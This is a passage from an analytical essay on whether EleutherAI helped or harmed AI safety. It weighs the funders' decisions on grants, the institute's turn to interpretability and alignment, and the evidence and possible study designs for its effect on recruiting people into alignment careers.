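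Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI. The money was for Nora Belrose to study interpretability and hire other researchers to help. EleutherAI now lists her as head of an interpretability team with two other members.

The two funders' decisions are compatible. The Long-Term Future Fund declined to fund EleutherAI as it then was but said what kind of work it would consider, and Open Philanthropy later funded work of that kind. Open Philanthropy had not reviewed the earlier application, though one of its employees had taken part in the Long-Term Future Fund's decision as a fund member.

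In the meantime, EleutherAI had become a nonprofit institute under new leaders and stopped trying to build the largest open model. EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* says the institute would take on a new project only if it believed the project would not increase existential risk on balance, and that it would check this even for projects that looked like alignment research. Huebner, one of the new leaders, also posted the piece on an alignment forum in May 2023. The condition is looser than Hendrycks's strict rule, because it allows some gain in capabilities if the safety benefit is large enough. EleutherAI did not explain how it would weigh the two.

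Biderman says she and Belrose won Open Philanthropy over by describing their research on sparse autoencoders and on methods for reading a model's predictions layer by layer and extracting its internal knowledge. Some of the funder's staff were surprised to learn that they shared interests with EleutherAI, so they had evidently not followed its turn to interpretability closely.

Both decisions are evidence of what informed people thought, but neither settles EleutherAI's net effect. A funder considers where new money will do the most good, so its decision whether to support Belrose doesn't show whether it admires or regrets the Pile. The only source here for the first decision is one participant's memory. At most, the two decisions suggest that people who worried about AI risk valued EleutherAI's researchers more than its large models, which is roughly what the interviewer's numbers imply.

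### Whether EleutherAI brought people into alignment

The case that EleutherAI's net effect was positive therefore depends heavily on recruitment. Leahy said that five core members had changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI, four of them to work on alignment. He also knew several professors who had come to the server out of interest in scaling and left convinced that alignment might be important.

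Leahy, Black and Gao all went on to work on alignment, but EleutherAI's contribution to their careers is less clear. Leahy did not need the group to introduce him to the subject. In 2019, a year before it existed, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded him to hold back a copy he had made of GPT-2. EleutherAI did give him colleagues, experience with large models and a route to funding. Nat Friedman approached the group in late 2021, donated money, and asked Leahy whether he had thought about starting a company. Friedman later invested in Conjecture.

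There is better evidence that the group as a whole became more interested in alignment. Huebner writes that many core members thought alignment was important at first, but mostly discussed it in one channel while working on other things. It later became the central interest of much of the leadership. The server hosted reading groups, including a modified version of an existing alignment course, and some members won prizes in a contest for ideas on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. But alignment was also attracting more attention elsewhere as language models improved in these years, and some of these people might have become interested without EleutherAI.

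EleutherAI also helped people into other careers. It lists three organisations founded by departing members, of which only Conjecture works on alignment in the sense that worries people like Leahy. CarperAI worked on spreading the training method behind ChatGPT, and had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers within eight months. MedARC applies AI to medicine. Another contributor, Wes Brown, tried GPT-Neo because he was looking for an AI storyteller. He later helped build NovelAI's service, CoreWeave's cluster for GPT-NeoX-20B and the system behind goose.ai, and he credits EleutherAI with his move into machine learning infrastructure.

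Even if EleutherAI sent as many people into capabilities as into alignment, the net effect could still be good for safety, because alignment is a much smaller field. Suppose 500 people work on alignment and 50,000 on capabilities. One more person adds 0.2% to the first group but only 0.002% to the second. This argument works only if the new alignment researchers do useful work and don't themselves speed up capabilities much. It also assumes that everyone is average, and some of EleutherAI's engineers were far from average. A person who can train a large model efficiently may be very useful to a company that has few such people.

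Researchers could test the recruitment claim much better than anyone has so far. They could use the public chat and the records of code changes to list everyone who contributed regularly in, say, early 2021, before looking up what those people did later. Leahy's five are a poor sample because he picked them after the fact and counted only people who had changed jobs. Old posts would show who already cared about alignment when they joined. The researchers could then compare the group with contributors to BigScience or LAION, which attracted similar people but paid much less attention to alignment. If 15% of EleutherAI's newcomers later worked on alignment and 10% of the others did, EleutherAI would get credit for only about a third of its newcomers' alignment careers.

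That comparison would still have a flaw, since people with a slight interest in alignment may have preferred EleutherAI from the start. EleutherAI's annual mentored research programme, the Summer of Open AI Research, could provide a better one. If the programme gets more applications than it can accept, EleutherAI could follow the careers of people who just got in and people who just missed out. The two groups should be similar in ability and interests, so a large difference in how many later work on alignment would probably be due to the programme. The result would show what EleutherAI does for newcomers now, when safety is one of its main research areas, but would be only weak evidence of what the chat server did for them in 2021.
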